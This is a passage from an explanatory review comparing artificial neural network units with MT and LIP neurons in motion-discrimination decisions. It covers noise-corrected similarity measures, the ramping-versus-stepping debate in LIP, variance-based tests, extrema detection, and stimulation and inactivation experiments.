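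Both scores need a correction for noise. Feather and colleagues divide the raw score by the square root of the product of two consistencies, one for the neuron's responses across repeats and one for the model's predictions when the researcher fits the readout to different repeats. Suppose these are 0.64 and 0.81, and the model's predictions correlate with the neuron's responses at 0.36. The corrected score is 0.36/√(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.50, half of a perfect score of 1. But if predictions from another animal's neurons reach only 0.60 after the same correction, the model is at 83% of the between-animal ceiling, and there might be little room for a better model to improve on it.

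Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the between-animal level in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, which helps recognise objects, and in the mouse visual cortex, but fall far short of it in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex. Their review gives no such figure for MT or LIP, and Trepka and colleagues don't report one for their recordings, so nobody can yet say how close 0.338 is to the between-animal level. The calculation is possible in principle because both monkeys in Trepka and colleagues' study watched the same 40 test clips, but it would have to account for differences in where the monkeys were looking and which parts of the screen their neurons responded to.

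Feather and colleagues also propose a formal test that compares the distances between animals with the distances between the model and each animal. A model passes if the two sets don't differ significantly and the model's distances are not systematically larger. A small sample makes the first condition easy to meet. Three animals give three distances of each kind, and six values can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so a rank-sum test cannot give a p-value below 1/20, or 0.05, even if the model is further from every animal than any two animals are from each other. Monkey experiments often have only two or three animals, so the size of the difference and its uncertainty are more informative than whether the model passes.

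### What happens when animals are matched one to one

The between-animal ceiling depends on the measure. If one-to-one matching gives a low score between two monkeys, a network's low score doesn't count against it, and reaching the ceiling is only weak evidence in its favor. Thobani and colleagues therefore look for the strictest measure that still maps one animal's responses onto another's as accurately as possible. They call the set of mappings it allows the inter-animal transform class.

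The first test compared copies of one image-recognition network, trained from different random starting weights, because every unit in a network can be recorded. Soft matching, the strictest method tested, predicted one copy's units from another's less accurately than linear readout did. Surprisingly for a strict method, it was also worse at telling layers apart, because it often failed to match a layer with the same layer in another copy. It even gave layers 2 and 3 a lower similarity score than layers 2 and 4.

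Linear readout also had a problem, because the activation function, which turns a unit's input into its output, disturbed the linear relationship between copies. In every layer, the units' summed inputs were close to linearly related between copies, but their outputs were less so. Thobani and colleagues corrected for this by undoing the function in one copy, applying a linear readout, and applying the function again to predict the other copy. This predicted the units better than an ordinary linear readout and almost as well as a much more flexible seven-layer network. It also separated the layers better than either.

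The order was similar in recordings from 31 mice that viewed 118 images and other stimuli. Soft matching was worst at predicting one animal's neurons from those of the others, linear readout was better, and a readout that approximately accounted for the activation function was better still. In human brain scans, linear readout did best, and soft matching again did poorly.

This is good evidence that strict matching underestimates how alike two brains are, but it has gaps. None of the data come from MT or LIP. The copied networks differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data, while real animals differ in more ways. The mouse recordings sampled a small fraction of each area's neurons, so a neuron's true counterpart in another mouse was probably not in the sample. This is a bigger problem for a method that needs individual partners than for one that can combine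 many neurons. Each point in a brain scan pools the activity of many neurons, so we can learn little from the scans about matching single cells.

Thobani and colleagues also recommend running the readout both ways, from units to neurons and from neurons to units. In the earlier example of a layer with 2 MT-like units and 126 that follow the background colour, MT neurons would predict the 2 MT-like units but not the other 126, which would reveal the difference. In human visual areas, several networks predicted brain responses almost equally well but differed clearly in how well brain responses predicted their units. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that, when predicting units from neurons, a unit may seem to have no counterpart merely because the experimenters didn't record the right neurons. This direction also cannot detect a reversible mixture, because A and B predict S and D as perfectly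 as S and D predict A and B.

### Whether single units are the right thing to compare

Researchers agree that artificial networks and brains carry some information in patterns across many units or neurons. They disagree about whether a single unit can be meaningfully matched to a neuron or is only one arbitrary direction among many in the activity of its layer.

The main argument against matching single units with neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units because each unit helps represent several. Two networks can then contain the same features but combine them differently. Suppose a unit in one network adds rightward motion to the redness of the background, and a unit in another adds rightward motion to its brightness. If all three features vary independently and by the same amount, the two units correlate at only 0.5, so a one-to-one score would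 underestimate the networks' similarity even though both represent rightward motion equally well. Researchers can try to separate the features first and then match those, instead of units, with neurons. One way to separate them is with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. But if the neurons also mix features, researchers have to separate those as well, and a few hundred recorded neurons may be too few for that.

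Even a unit with one clear function may have no counterpart among the neurons. Unit D in the mixing example signals rightward motion when positive and leftward motion when negative, but no single neuron could signal both by firing. The stimuli can also hide a mixture. If they are dots on a plain background, the unit that adds motion to redness would look like a pure motion unit.

However, some evidence suggests that single units are not arbitrary. Thobani and colleagues cite Khosla and Williams's finding that units in different networks, and probably neurons in different brains, have similar tuning curves, and that mixing them freely destroys this similarity. They suggest that the best measure, which nobody has built yet, will lie between soft matching and linear readout and allow mixing only within small groups of units.

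The best comparison may also differ between the two areas. Many MT neurons have a stable preferred direction that a single unit can match. In LIP, So and Shadlen found that different neurons can carry the decision signal at different times within a single trial, so a readout from the whole layer is the fairer comparison for accumulated evidence.

A researcher can test how much single units matter in a particular network before using any recordings. Wispinski and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design, which makes 45 pairs. For each pair, one could match the convolutional units one to one on half of the videos and calculate the correlations on the other half, then do the same with a linear readout. If one-to-one matching gives a correlation of 0.9, the task and design largely determine what each unit does, and it makes sense to look for each unit's counterpart in MT. If it gives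 0.3 while the readout gives 0.9, the networks share information but not individual units, so a close match between one of those units and a neuron would probably not reappear in another network of the same design.

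## Telling accumulation from processes that give the same averages

A unit can match an LIP neuron's average response even if one of them accumulates evidence and the other doesn't, because an average can ramp when no single trial does. Suppose a neuron's firing jumps once per trial from 20 to 60 spikes per second, at a moment equally likely to fall anywhere in the trial. Once a fraction p of the trial has passed, the neuron has jumped on a fraction p of trials, so across trials

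average rate = 20 + 40p

variance of the rate = 1,600 · p(1 − p)

| Part of the trial that has passed | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Variance | 0 | 300 | 400 | 300 | 0 |

The average climbs in a straight line. Halfway through, it is 40, a rate at which this neuron never fires.

The usual checks on an average don't reveal the jumps. If strong motion brings all the jumps into the first half of the trial, the average climbs twice as fast, so the build-up slope depends on coherence as it would in an accumulator. Aligning the trials to the response helps only if the response always follows the jump by the same delay. If the delay varies, the response-aligned average also ramps.

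### Steps or ramps in LIP

Researchers often describe the accumulation of noisy evidence as drift-diffusion, because the total drifts in the direction of the motion while noise makes it wander. Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, tested whether the firing rates of single LIP neurons behave this way or jump from one level to another. They took 40 neurons whose average responses ramped and depended on the monkey's choice from the recordings of Meister and colleagues, and fitted two models to each neuron's spikes. In the ramping model, the firing rate drifts and wanders until it reaches an upper bound. In the stepping model, the rate starts at an intermediate level and jumps once, up or down, at a random time. The fits did not use the monkey's choices.

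The researchers compared the models with the deviance information criterion (DIC), which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for flexibility. The stepping model did better for 31 of the 40 neurons. A difference of more than 10 usually counts as strong evidence, and by that standard the stepping model was better for 25 neurons and the ramping model for 6. The stepping model also reproduced the variance of the responses better, with an R² of 0.40. The ramping model's R² was −0.49, which means its predictions were worse than always guessing the mean.

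When Latimer and colleagues aligned the trials to the jump times the model inferred, the average changed abruptly. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out ramps. A program that searches for jumps in noisy ramps will align the trials to chance bursts of spikes, and the average will also show a jump.

Their critics included several researchers who had built the case for accumulation in LIP. In a *Comment* on the paper, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the monkey's accuracy had not improved with longer viewing. They estimated that the monkey accumulated evidence for only 70 to 310 milliseconds in trials that lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. If that period began at a different time on each trial, the stepping model could account for the variation, but the ramping model could not, because its ramp had to start at a fixed time.

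They also cited experiments in which monkeys saw a series of shapes, each worth a known amount of evidence. LIP firing rose or fell with each shape. If neurons jumped only once, later shapes should have had less effect, because more of the neurons would already have jumped. The effect did not shrink. Latimer and colleagues replied in their *Response to Comment* (2016) that these points concerned claims they had not made, and that they had found only that stepping described most of the spike trains better.

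*Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2016) makes a more technical criticism of that finding. The ramping model had an upper bound but nothing to stop the firing rate from falling. When the evidence went against a neuron's target, the model's rate dropped almost to zero and usually stayed there. Real LIP neurons level off at about 10 spikes per second, and the stepping model can match this by jumping down to that rate.

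Suppose a neuron fires three spikes in the last 300 milliseconds of a trial. If spikes occur independently, the probability of exactly three is 0.22 under a model with a rate of 10 spikes per second, but only 0.0005 under a model with a rate of 0.5 spikes per second. This difference adds about 12 points to the DIC of the model with the lower rate. A single trial could therefore outweigh the 10 points that count as strong evidence, even though its late spikes carry no information about how the neuron reached its final rate.

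Zylberberg and Shadlen demonstrated the bias with simulated neurons that all followed drift-diffusion. Using the original code, the comparison correctly favoured ramping in all but one simulation. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second, it strongly favoured stepping. The real neurons fit this explanation. The comparison favoured ramping for 5 of the 9 neurons with a low state below 2 spikes per second, but for only 4 of the other 31.

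They did not fit a corrected ramping model. Zoltowski and colleagues later fit one in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics* (2019), giving it a nonzero baseline and making its output level off at high values. The revised model accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model, but in many neurons the fitted ramp fluctuated so much from moment to moment that it was hard to tell from a jump.

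The result of such a comparison therefore depends heavily on model details unrelated to how a decision forms. The same problem appears outside LIP. In *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, about half of single trials fitted a ramp better and half fitted a step better. For LIP, the original finding that stepping models fitted most neurons better is no longer good evidence that most of these neurons jump, but there is also no good evidence that they all ramp.

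### What the variance across trials adds

An earlier method looks for accumulation without fitting a full model to each spike train. If a neuron's rate follows a running total of noisy samples, the rates on different trials should spread apart as time passes. Spike counts don't show this spread directly, because they would vary even if the rate were the same on every trial. Churchland, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Variance as a Signature of Neural Computations during Decision Making*, estimated the spread by subtracting the variance due to spiking:

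variance of expected counts = s² − φ · N

Here s² is the variance of the spike counts in a short window, N is their average, and φ is the variance per spike that random spiking would produce. φ is 1 for spikes that occur independently.

In a 60-millisecond window halfway through the trial, the jumping neuron's expected count is 1.2 spikes on the half of trials where it has not yet jumped and 3.6 on the half where it has, so N is 2.4. With φ equal to 1, s² is 3.84, and subtracting 2.4 leaves 1.44, which is the variance of the expected count across trials.

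Nobody can measure φ directly in a real neuron. Churchland and colleagues used the largest value that never made the estimated variance negative, so changes in the variance over time are more reliable than its absolute size. In 70 LIP neurons, the variance began to rise about 170 milliseconds after motion onset and then grew linearly, as it would in drift-diffusion. It fell steeply shortly before saccades into the response field, which fits a common bound, but stayed roughly level before saccades away from the field.

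They also calculated the correlation between a neuron's expected counts at different times in the same trial. This distinguishes some processes that have the same variance. The table compares six idealised processes when the motion has no overall direction, with the variance after the first sample set to 1.

| Process | Variance after 4 samples | Variance after 9 samples | Correlation between samples 1 and 9 |
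|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up all samples | 4 | 9 | 0.33 |
| Follows the current sample | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Adds up samples but loses a tenth at each step | 3.0 | 4.5 | 0.20 |
| Ramps steadily, with a random slope on each trial | 16 | 81 | 1 |
| Multiplies fresh noise by the time elapsed | 16 | 81 | 0 |
| Jumps once, up or down, at a random time | 4 | 9 | 0.33 |

The LIP recordings resembled the first row and clearly differed from the random slopes and the multiplied noise. But the first and last rows are identical. If a process is equally likely to jump up or down by the same amount, and the jump is equally likely at each of the nine steps, it has exactly the same variance and correlations as a running total, so neither measure can distinguish the two.

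To test for jumps in firing rate, Churchland and colleagues used only trials that ended with a choice of the target in the response field, because the neurons had no common final state before choices of the other target. They took spike counts from the beginning of the decision as the low state and counts from just before the saccade as the high state, and mixed the two to reproduce the average ramp. The mixture had more variance than the real responses (p < 0.002). This is evidence against a simple jump from a common low state to a common high state, but only for choices of the target in the response field.

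### Recording many neurons at once

A population can accumulate evidence even if every neuron's firing rate jumps, as long as the neurons jump at different times within the same trial. Latimer and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, and *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* explores it in a simulated circuit. Recordings from one neuron at a time cannot show whether neurons jump at different times within a trial.

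In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) used probes to record 54 to 203 LIP neurons at once while two monkeys performed the reaction-time task in eight sessions. They reduced the activity at each moment to one number, a weighted sum over the neurons, and chose one set of weights to make the sum approximate a straight ramp on each trial. Two measures that weren't fitted to a ramp gave similar results, so the results don't seem to depend on that fitting. One was the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variation in average activity. The other was a plain average of the neurons whose response fields covered one of the targets.

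The single-trial traces meandered and spread apart, while their average rose steadily. On trials with 0 or 3.2% coherence, the variance of the traces grew almost linearly at first, and their correlations over time closely followed the drift-diffusion prediction after an adjustment for noise unrelated to the decision.

Steinemann and colleagues also related the signal to behaviour, using the first 300 milliseconds of accumulation on trials in which the monkey responded at least 670 milliseconds after motion onset. Among trials with the same motion, a higher signal predicted that the monkey would choose the target on the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, and that it would respond faster when it did. Both relationships grew stronger with time.

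Earlier values also added much less information once the researchers knew the value at 550 milliseconds. In a running total, the later value already includes the earlier evidence. For example, if E is 6 after four samples and 9 after seven, someone who knows the 9 gains nothing from learning the 6. The reduction was significant in 47 of 48 comparisons, but it was not complete. Simulations suggested that it was about as incomplete as one would expect from recording so few of LIP's neurons.

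By contrast, the activity of the direction-selective neurons that seem to carry the momentary evidence was only weakly related to the choice, and this relationship did not strengthen over time. These neurons also became selective about 100 milliseconds before the neurons with response fields over a target.

These results are the best evidence so far that activity in LIP follows accumulated evidence within a single decision. They describe the summed activity of many neurons, which doesn't show whether each neuron ramps or jumps. The variance and correlations would also be the same if the whole population jumped once, together, as in the last row of the table. The meandering traces are evidence against a shared jump, but the paper compares its measurements only with drift-diffusion, not with a stepping model of the population.

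Single-trial activity can also distinguish two areas with similar averages. Stine and colleagues (2023), in *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, found that LIP and the superior colliculus, which receives signals from LIP, had similar average responses for much of the decision but followed different processes on single trials. Neurons in the colliculus also fired a large burst beginning about 150 milliseconds before the saccade. An LSTM unit that resembles the LIP average might therefore behave more like the colliculus on single trials.

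### Adapting the tests to units without noise

The networks of Wispinski and colleagues have no internal noise, so if a researcher repeatedly shows one of them the same video and holds its action at "wait", each unit will respond identically every time. The variance across repeats is therefore zero at every moment, whether or not the unit accumulates evidence.

The variance test requires many different videos with the same coherence and direction, so that the differences between their random dots replace noisy evidence. Artificial units have no spiking variance to subtract, so φ is 0 and the ordinary variance across videos is enough. In a 180 Hz network, the researcher should take one reading per video frame, because the three passes within a frame receive the same dots.

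An LSTM unit's output h flattens out as its cell state c grows, so the variance of h may stop growing or fall while c is still accumulating. This could look like the drop in variance that LIP neurons show at the end of a decision.

The researcher also knows where every dot was, which makes a stronger test possible. The difference between the numbers of leftward and rightward jumps in each frame gives the momentary evidence e(1), e(2) and so on. One can then fit

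activity after n samples = b + w₁ · e(1) + w₂ · e(2) + … + wₙ · e(n)

to half of the videos and test it on the rest. For a perfect accumulator, all the weights are equal. For a unit that loses a tenth of its total at each step, each weight is 0.9 times the next. If the unit follows the current sample, only the last weight differs from zero. When the weights are equal but the equation predicts single trials poorly, something other than simple accumulation is going on, perhaps a jump.

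Jumps are easy to recognise in a noiseless unit. The researcher can divide the largest absolute change between two successive frames by the sum of all the absolute changes in the trial. A unit that jumps once scores 1, and one that changes equally over nine frames scores 1/9. This calculation would be almost useless on a single neuron's spikes, but for units it might quickly settle whether activity ramps or jumps, a question LIP researchers have argued about for years. Wispinski and colleagues plotted averages for their units, so the preprint doesn't show which happens on individual trials.

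### Choosing on a single large sample

An observer can also choose sensibly without adding samples up, by responding to the first one that is large enough, a strategy called extrema detection. In the invented trial from the first section, the samples were +3, −1, +4, +1, −3, +5 and +3. An accumulator with a bound of 10 chose "right" at the seventh sample. An extrema detector that responds to any sample of 5 or more in either direction would have chosen "right" at the sixth.

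Extrema detection also produces the usual pattern of faster and more accurate responses to stronger motion. Suppose the samples follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the detector responds to the first sample above 2 or below −2:

| Motion | Average sample | Accuracy from the first sample alone | Accuracy of the detector | Average number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
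| Weak | 0.2 | 58% | 72% | 20 |
| Strong | 1 | 84% | 99% | 6 |

The detector bases its choice on a single sample, but it is much more accurate than choosing from the first sample because it waits for an extreme one. Extreme samples are more likely than ordinary ones to indicate the correct choice.

Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*, compared accumulation with two non-integration strategies, extrema detection and taking a snapshot of the evidence at a random moment. Several accepted signs of accumulation also appeared under these strategies. The researchers identified why the strategies could mimic accumulation and designed a motion task to prevent this. All but one of the people they tested showed prolonged accumulation.

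The extrema model can imitate accumulation partly because researchers don't know in advance how sensitive an observer is to each sample. With weak motion, a choice based on the sum of 20 samples would be right 81% of the time, while the extrema model, which also waits for 20 samples on average, is right only 72% of the time. When fitted to an observer who is right 81% of the time, the model can match that accuracy by assuming that the samples have a larger mean. Measuring the observer's sensitivity separately prevents this adjustment.

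Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues (2023) used tasks with separate samples of known strength, so they could measure how each sample affected the choice. For an accumulator, doubling a sample's strength doubles its contribution to the total. For an extrema detector, small samples hardly matter and a single large one can determine the choice. *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions* reports that large samples did not have this disproportionate influence in monkeys, rats or humans. In all three species, an accumulation model also explained choices better than the alternatives did.

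With a network, the researcher can choose the exact sequence of evidence. Suppose a network responds at once to a sample of 10 but does not respond after a single sample of 6. The researcher then shows it two samples of 6 in a row. An accumulator with a bound between 6 and 10 will respond to the second, but an extrema detector will not. As a control, the researcher should also show a sample of 0 followed by one of 6. If the network responds to that 6 too, its threshold may have fallen with time.

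### Networks without recurrence or without noise

Wispinski and colleagues trained two more sets of nine networks to find out what their main result depended on. One set, the control group, had no LSTM layer. The other had the usual design but was trained only on dots with 100% coherence.

The networks without recurrence could not keep a total, yet they learned the task faster than the recurrent ones, and their choices and response times depended on coherence in a similar way. Their average accuracy was also well above 80.3%, the score of the handmade model after one sample (t(8) = 41.11).

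The explanation is probably that, as the table above shows, the 80.3% model has to choose after its first sample, whereas a network can wait for a better one. Wispinski and colleagues describe 80.3% as the maximum accuracy achievable from a single time step of motion, but this is true only if the observer cannot choose which time step to use. Exceeding 80.3% therefore doesn't show that a network accumulates evidence, and neither does the main group's 93.3%.

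The evidence against extrema detection in the recurrent networks is that the example LSTM unit changed gradually before the response, while the example unit without recurrence changed only at the last time step. The comparison is useful because the network without recurrence couldn't accumulate. But it rests on averages from one unit in each kind of network. An LSTM unit that jumped at varying times before the response would produce the same gradual curve when averaged, so the comparison isn't evidence against abrupt steps in activity.

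The average accuracy of the networks trained without noise did not differ significantly from 80.3%. The researchers concluded that noise is necessary for accumulation to emerge reliably. That is plausible, since looking longer adds no information when the motion is always perfect, and waiting reduces the reward. But these networks first received noisy dots in testing, so they may have done badly because the input was unfamiliar. The preprint shows none of their internal activity, and accuracy alone, high or low, doesn't prove whether a network accumulates evidence.

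The networks without recurrence also raise a problem for the study's underlying theory that primates accumulate evidence because it earns more reward. If networks that can't accumulate perform much like those that can, the extra reward from accumulating in this task may be small. Comparing the average discounted reward of the two groups would test this, but the preprint doesn't give those figures.

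### One task, several solutions

Even networks that do accumulate evidence may do so with very different units. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2019) describes thousands of networks of several designs, including LSTM networks, trained on the same few tasks. In one task, a cue determined which of two streams of evidence the network had to accumulate. The underlying dynamics were often the same across designs, but the patterns of activity differed considerably, so standard similarity scores could make two networks look unalike.

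The researchers compared dynamics by looking for fixed points, which are states a network stays in when its input doesn't change. A network that accumulates evidence needs a nearly continuous line of fixed points, with each position on the line representing a different total. Two networks can both have such a line even if no unit in one resembles any unit in the other.

The reverse also happens. For example, one unit might add each sample to its previous activity, while another sums the activity of a chain of nine units that pass each sample along one place per step. The two units have identical activity for the first nine samples. At the tenth, the first sample leaves the chain, so the second unit's sum no longer includes it. A test with trials of nine samples or fewer would not reveal the difference.

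In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2024), Pagan, Tang and colleagues trained rats to accumulate one kind of evidence and ignore another, depending on the context. They showed mathematically that three mechanisms, alone or combined, could do this. The rats all performed well, but they appeared to use different combinations of these mechanisms. A network that matches one animal's mechanism may therefore fail to match another's.

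Two layers can also represent the same total in different ways. In a model by Howard, Luzardo and Tiganj (2018), from *Evidence accumulation in a Laplace domain decision space*, units in the first layer have activity

exp(−s · d)

where d is the distance between the accumulated evidence and a decision bound, and s differs from unit to unit. Each unit in the second layer responds most at one particular distance. As the total approaches the bound, the layers behave like this, with invented values for the second:

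| Unit | d = 10 | d = 5 | d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, s = 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 1 |
| First layer, s = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Second layer, prefers d = 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The first two units build up to a common level, as LIP neurons do on average. The third rises and then falls, so it would fail the tests for build-up and convergence even though it depends on the same total. Researchers can avoid missing such units by plotting each unit's activity against the accumulated evidence, calculated from the dots, as well as against time.

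Fixed points can also distinguish accumulation from stepping in a whole layer. The researcher shows a network videos that end with five different totals, then blank frames with the action held at "wait". If the layer settles into five different states, in the order of the totals, it can hold a graded amount of evidence. If it settles into only three, one for "left", one for "right" and one for "undecided", it behaves like the stepping model, even if its average activity rises smoothly.

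## Perturbing units and neurons to test what they do

A unit can respond exactly like an MT or LIP neuron and still have no influence on the network's choices. The unit's inputs drive its responses, but those responses can affect the choices only through its outgoing connections. To find out what a unit contributes, a researcher has to change its activity and see what happens to the choices.

In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a network to work out the curvature of simple surfaces from their shading. Its units developed receptive fields much like those of visual cortex neurons that researchers usually describe as edge or bar detectors. Nobody had associated such neurons with shading. They concluded that a neuron's receptive field alone is a poor guide to its function, and that researchers also need to know its "projective field", meaning its connections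 to later stages.

In an invented example, four units each feed the network's "right" output. Each unit's contribution is its activity multiplied by the weight of its connection to that output, so its effect depends on the connection as well as the activity.

| Unit | Activity, rightward motion | Activity, leftward motion | Outgoing weight | Contribution, rightward | Contribution, leftward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
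| A | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 2 | −0.5 | −5 | −1 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |

Three hypothetical network units, A, B and C, have identical tuning. Silencing A makes the network miss rightward motion more often, silencing B makes it choose "right" more often, and silencing C has no effect. A fourth unit, D, has no direction selectivity, but silencing it biases the network towards "left" on every trial. Inhibitory connections like B's are plausible, since the average weights from V1 to MT units in MotionNet were mainly inhibitory.

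### Stimulating MT and LIP

Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) concluded from the early lesion, recording and stimulation experiments that judgements of motion "rely heavily" on direction-selective neurons in MT.

Stimulation works in MT because neighbouring neurons prefer similar directions, so a weak current excites neurons that mostly share a preferred direction. In the reaction-time task, monkeys then choose that direction more often and more quickly. They take longer to choose the opposite direction, so the stimulated neurons influence the decision even on trials when the monkey doesn't choose their preferred direction.

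Hanks and colleagues did the corresponding experiment in LIP, at 24 sites in two monkeys. They used the standard arrangement, with one choice target in the neurons' response field. On a random half of trials, they stimulated from motion onset until the eyes began to move. To express the effect as an equivalent amount of motion, they fitted the choices with

p(target in the field) = 1 / (1 + e^−Q), where Q = b₀ + b₁ · C + b₂ · I

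Here C is signed coherence in per cent, and I is 1 on stimulated trials and 0 on the others. The equivalent motion is b₂/b₁. If b₁ is 0.15 and b₂ is 0.3, for example, stimulation is worth 2% coherence and raises choices of that target at 0% coherence from 50% to 57%. They converted the changes in reaction time in a similar way:

| Effect of LIP stimulation | Monkey B | Monkey S |
|---|---|---|
| More choices of the target in the field | 2.1% coherence | 1.0% |
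| Faster choices of that target | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Slower choices of the other target | 7.7% | 1.6% |

These effects were small but statistically significant. Stimulation never triggered an eye movement by itself. It also left reaction times unchanged when the monkeys only had to look at a single target, so it probably affected the decision and not just the movement.

Stimulating MT affected choices much more than stimulating LIP. At sites where stimulation of the two areas changed reaction times by similar amounts, its effect on choices was equivalent to a change in motion coherence of 11.1% in MT and 1.6% in LIP, even though the current in LIP was two to four times as strong. Hanks and colleagues explain the difference by proposing that MT stimulation adds to the evidence at every step, while LIP stimulation adds to the accumulated total. Suppose the evidence averages 2 per step and the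 bound is 20, so a decision takes 10 steps. Adding 1 to the evidence at every step shortens it to 7 steps, but adding 1 to the total once leaves 19 to go, which still takes 10 steps.

They tested this explanation by fitting a drift-diffusion model in which stimulation could add to the momentary evidence, the accumulated evidence, or both. For monkey B, the best fit for MT was an addition to the momentary evidence equivalent to 9.3% coherence, with no significant change to the accumulated evidence. For LIP, it was a constant addition to the accumulated evidence, equal to 16.9% of the distance to the bound, with no significant change to the momentary evidence. If the two bounds are equally far away, this constant addition should raise the share of choices in the favored direction at 0% coherence from 50% to (1 + 0.169)/2, or 58%.

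The size of the effect is also plausible. Hanks and colleagues estimated that MT stimulation had the effect of about 5 extra spikes per second. The same monkey's LIP neurons rose from 42 to 69 spikes per second during a decision, so 5 more would be 18.5% of that rise. This calculation is rough because it uses firing rates from other animals and assumes that the current affects both areas equally.

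The constant addition in the fit is easier to explain if the stimulated LIP neurons reflect a total that other neurons maintain, or if they are only a small part of the group that maintains it. The current in LIP lasted the whole trial, so if these neurons had stored the total themselves, the extra spikes should have accumulated, as they do when the current is in MT.

### Silencing MT and LIP

Stimulation can show that an area's activity can influence a choice, but not that the choice normally depends on that area. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) tested for this dependence by injecting muscimol, a drug that silences neurons for hours, into one area at a time (*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*). Two monkeys judged the direction of a 1,050-millisecond stimulus made of seven motion pulses.

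Recordings made beforehand suggested that LIP would matter more than MT. Choice probability, a version of the predictive index for trials with identical motion, averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, and LIP activity ramped as usual.

Inactivation gave the opposite result:

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with muscimol | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |
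| Change in the weight given to each pulse | Lower for all seven | No clear change |

Performance recovered when the researchers moved the motion to a part of the visual field that the inactivated MT neurons did not cover, so the drug had not simply made the monkeys drowsy. Judging by the reported test statistic, inactivating LIP could still have caused a loss of up to about 9%, but even that would be far smaller than the loss for MT.

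The drug did affect behaviour in another task, in which the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets. They chose the target on the side opposite the inactivated LIP about 9% less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. Katz and colleagues concluded that the decision-related activity in LIP may be a by-product of a decision that forms elsewhere. They were also sceptical of the stimulation results, because electric current can activate connected areas.

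High choice probability is therefore weak evidence that a neuron contributes to a choice. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, a more recent paper, separates causal from noncausal signals more directly. The researchers recorded local field potentials, which are voltage changes produced by many cells together, in MT and in V4, an area involved in recognising form. They measured how well these potentials predicted monkeys' choices before and after they silenced spiking at the same site. If the potentials still predict choices after the silencing, that remaining prediction can't depend on the silenced neurons' spikes.

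### When silencing LIP does impair choices

Katz and colleagues had placed a choice target in the part of the visual field affected by inactivating LIP, and suggested that placing the motion there instead might reveal more. Yang Zhou and David Freedman compared the two placements in 2019. Inactivating LIP impaired monkeys' decisions more when the stimulus they had to judge was in the affected field than when the response targets were. This fits the discovery that some LIP neurons with response fields over the dots are direction-selective, and suggests that LIP helps to evaluate what the monkey sees as well as to plan where it looks.

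Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, inactivated LIP in one hemisphere of four monkeys, using muscimol in three and an engineered receptor in the fourth. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. The researchers kept the dots on the unaffected side, but inactivation still impaired decisions temporarily.

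In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target opposite the inactivated side less often. In most sessions, this bias faded over a few hundred trials and was almost gone by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next. Recordings showed that the neurons stayed silent, so the bias did not fade because they had recovered. Two of the monkeys still neglected treats on the affected side at the end of the experiment, so they had compensated in the decision task but not in general.

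Averaging can easily hide a bias that fades. If choices of one target fall by 20 percentage points at first, and the deficit shrinks steadily to zero by trial 500, the average deficit over a session of 1,000 trials is only 5 points. It will be smaller still in later sessions.

This cannot fully explain the earlier negative result, because Katz and colleagues looked for changes within and across sessions and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections missed too many of the relevant neurons. They estimate that their own injections silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue. Katz and colleagues estimated that their injections silenced a sphere about 5 millimetres across, while the relevant region in Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys was 6 to 10 millimetres long, so untouched neurons at its edges could have taken over quickly. The difference in stimuli may also have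 mattered, because highly visible motion pulses might give a monkey less reason to accumulate evidence.

In both studies, inactivating LIP on one side had no consistent effect on sensitivity to motion. One would expect a change in bias if LIP in the other hemisphere can still represent the evidence for both choices. Jeurissen and colleagues write that "causation does not imply necessity". LIP probably contributes to these decisions, but other areas can replace much of its contribution. The evidence that motion judgements depend on MT is much stronger.

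### A network with only one route to the response

In Wispinski and colleagues' network, the LSTM layer is the only route from the video to the response. If a researcher fixed the output of all 128 LSTM units, the later layers would receive the same input however the dots moved, so the network would always give the same response or never respond.

If the network failed without its LSTM layer, that would not be evidence that the layer resembles LIP. The memoryless layer in Wispinski and colleagues' control networks is just as indispensable to those networks, although it cannot accumulate evidence. The network also cannot reproduce the main result from monkeys, whose performance survives, or soon recovers, when LIP is silenced. In this respect, the LSTM layer is more like the whole set of areas that carry the developing decision, including the prefrontal cortex and the superior colliculus,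 than like LIP alone.

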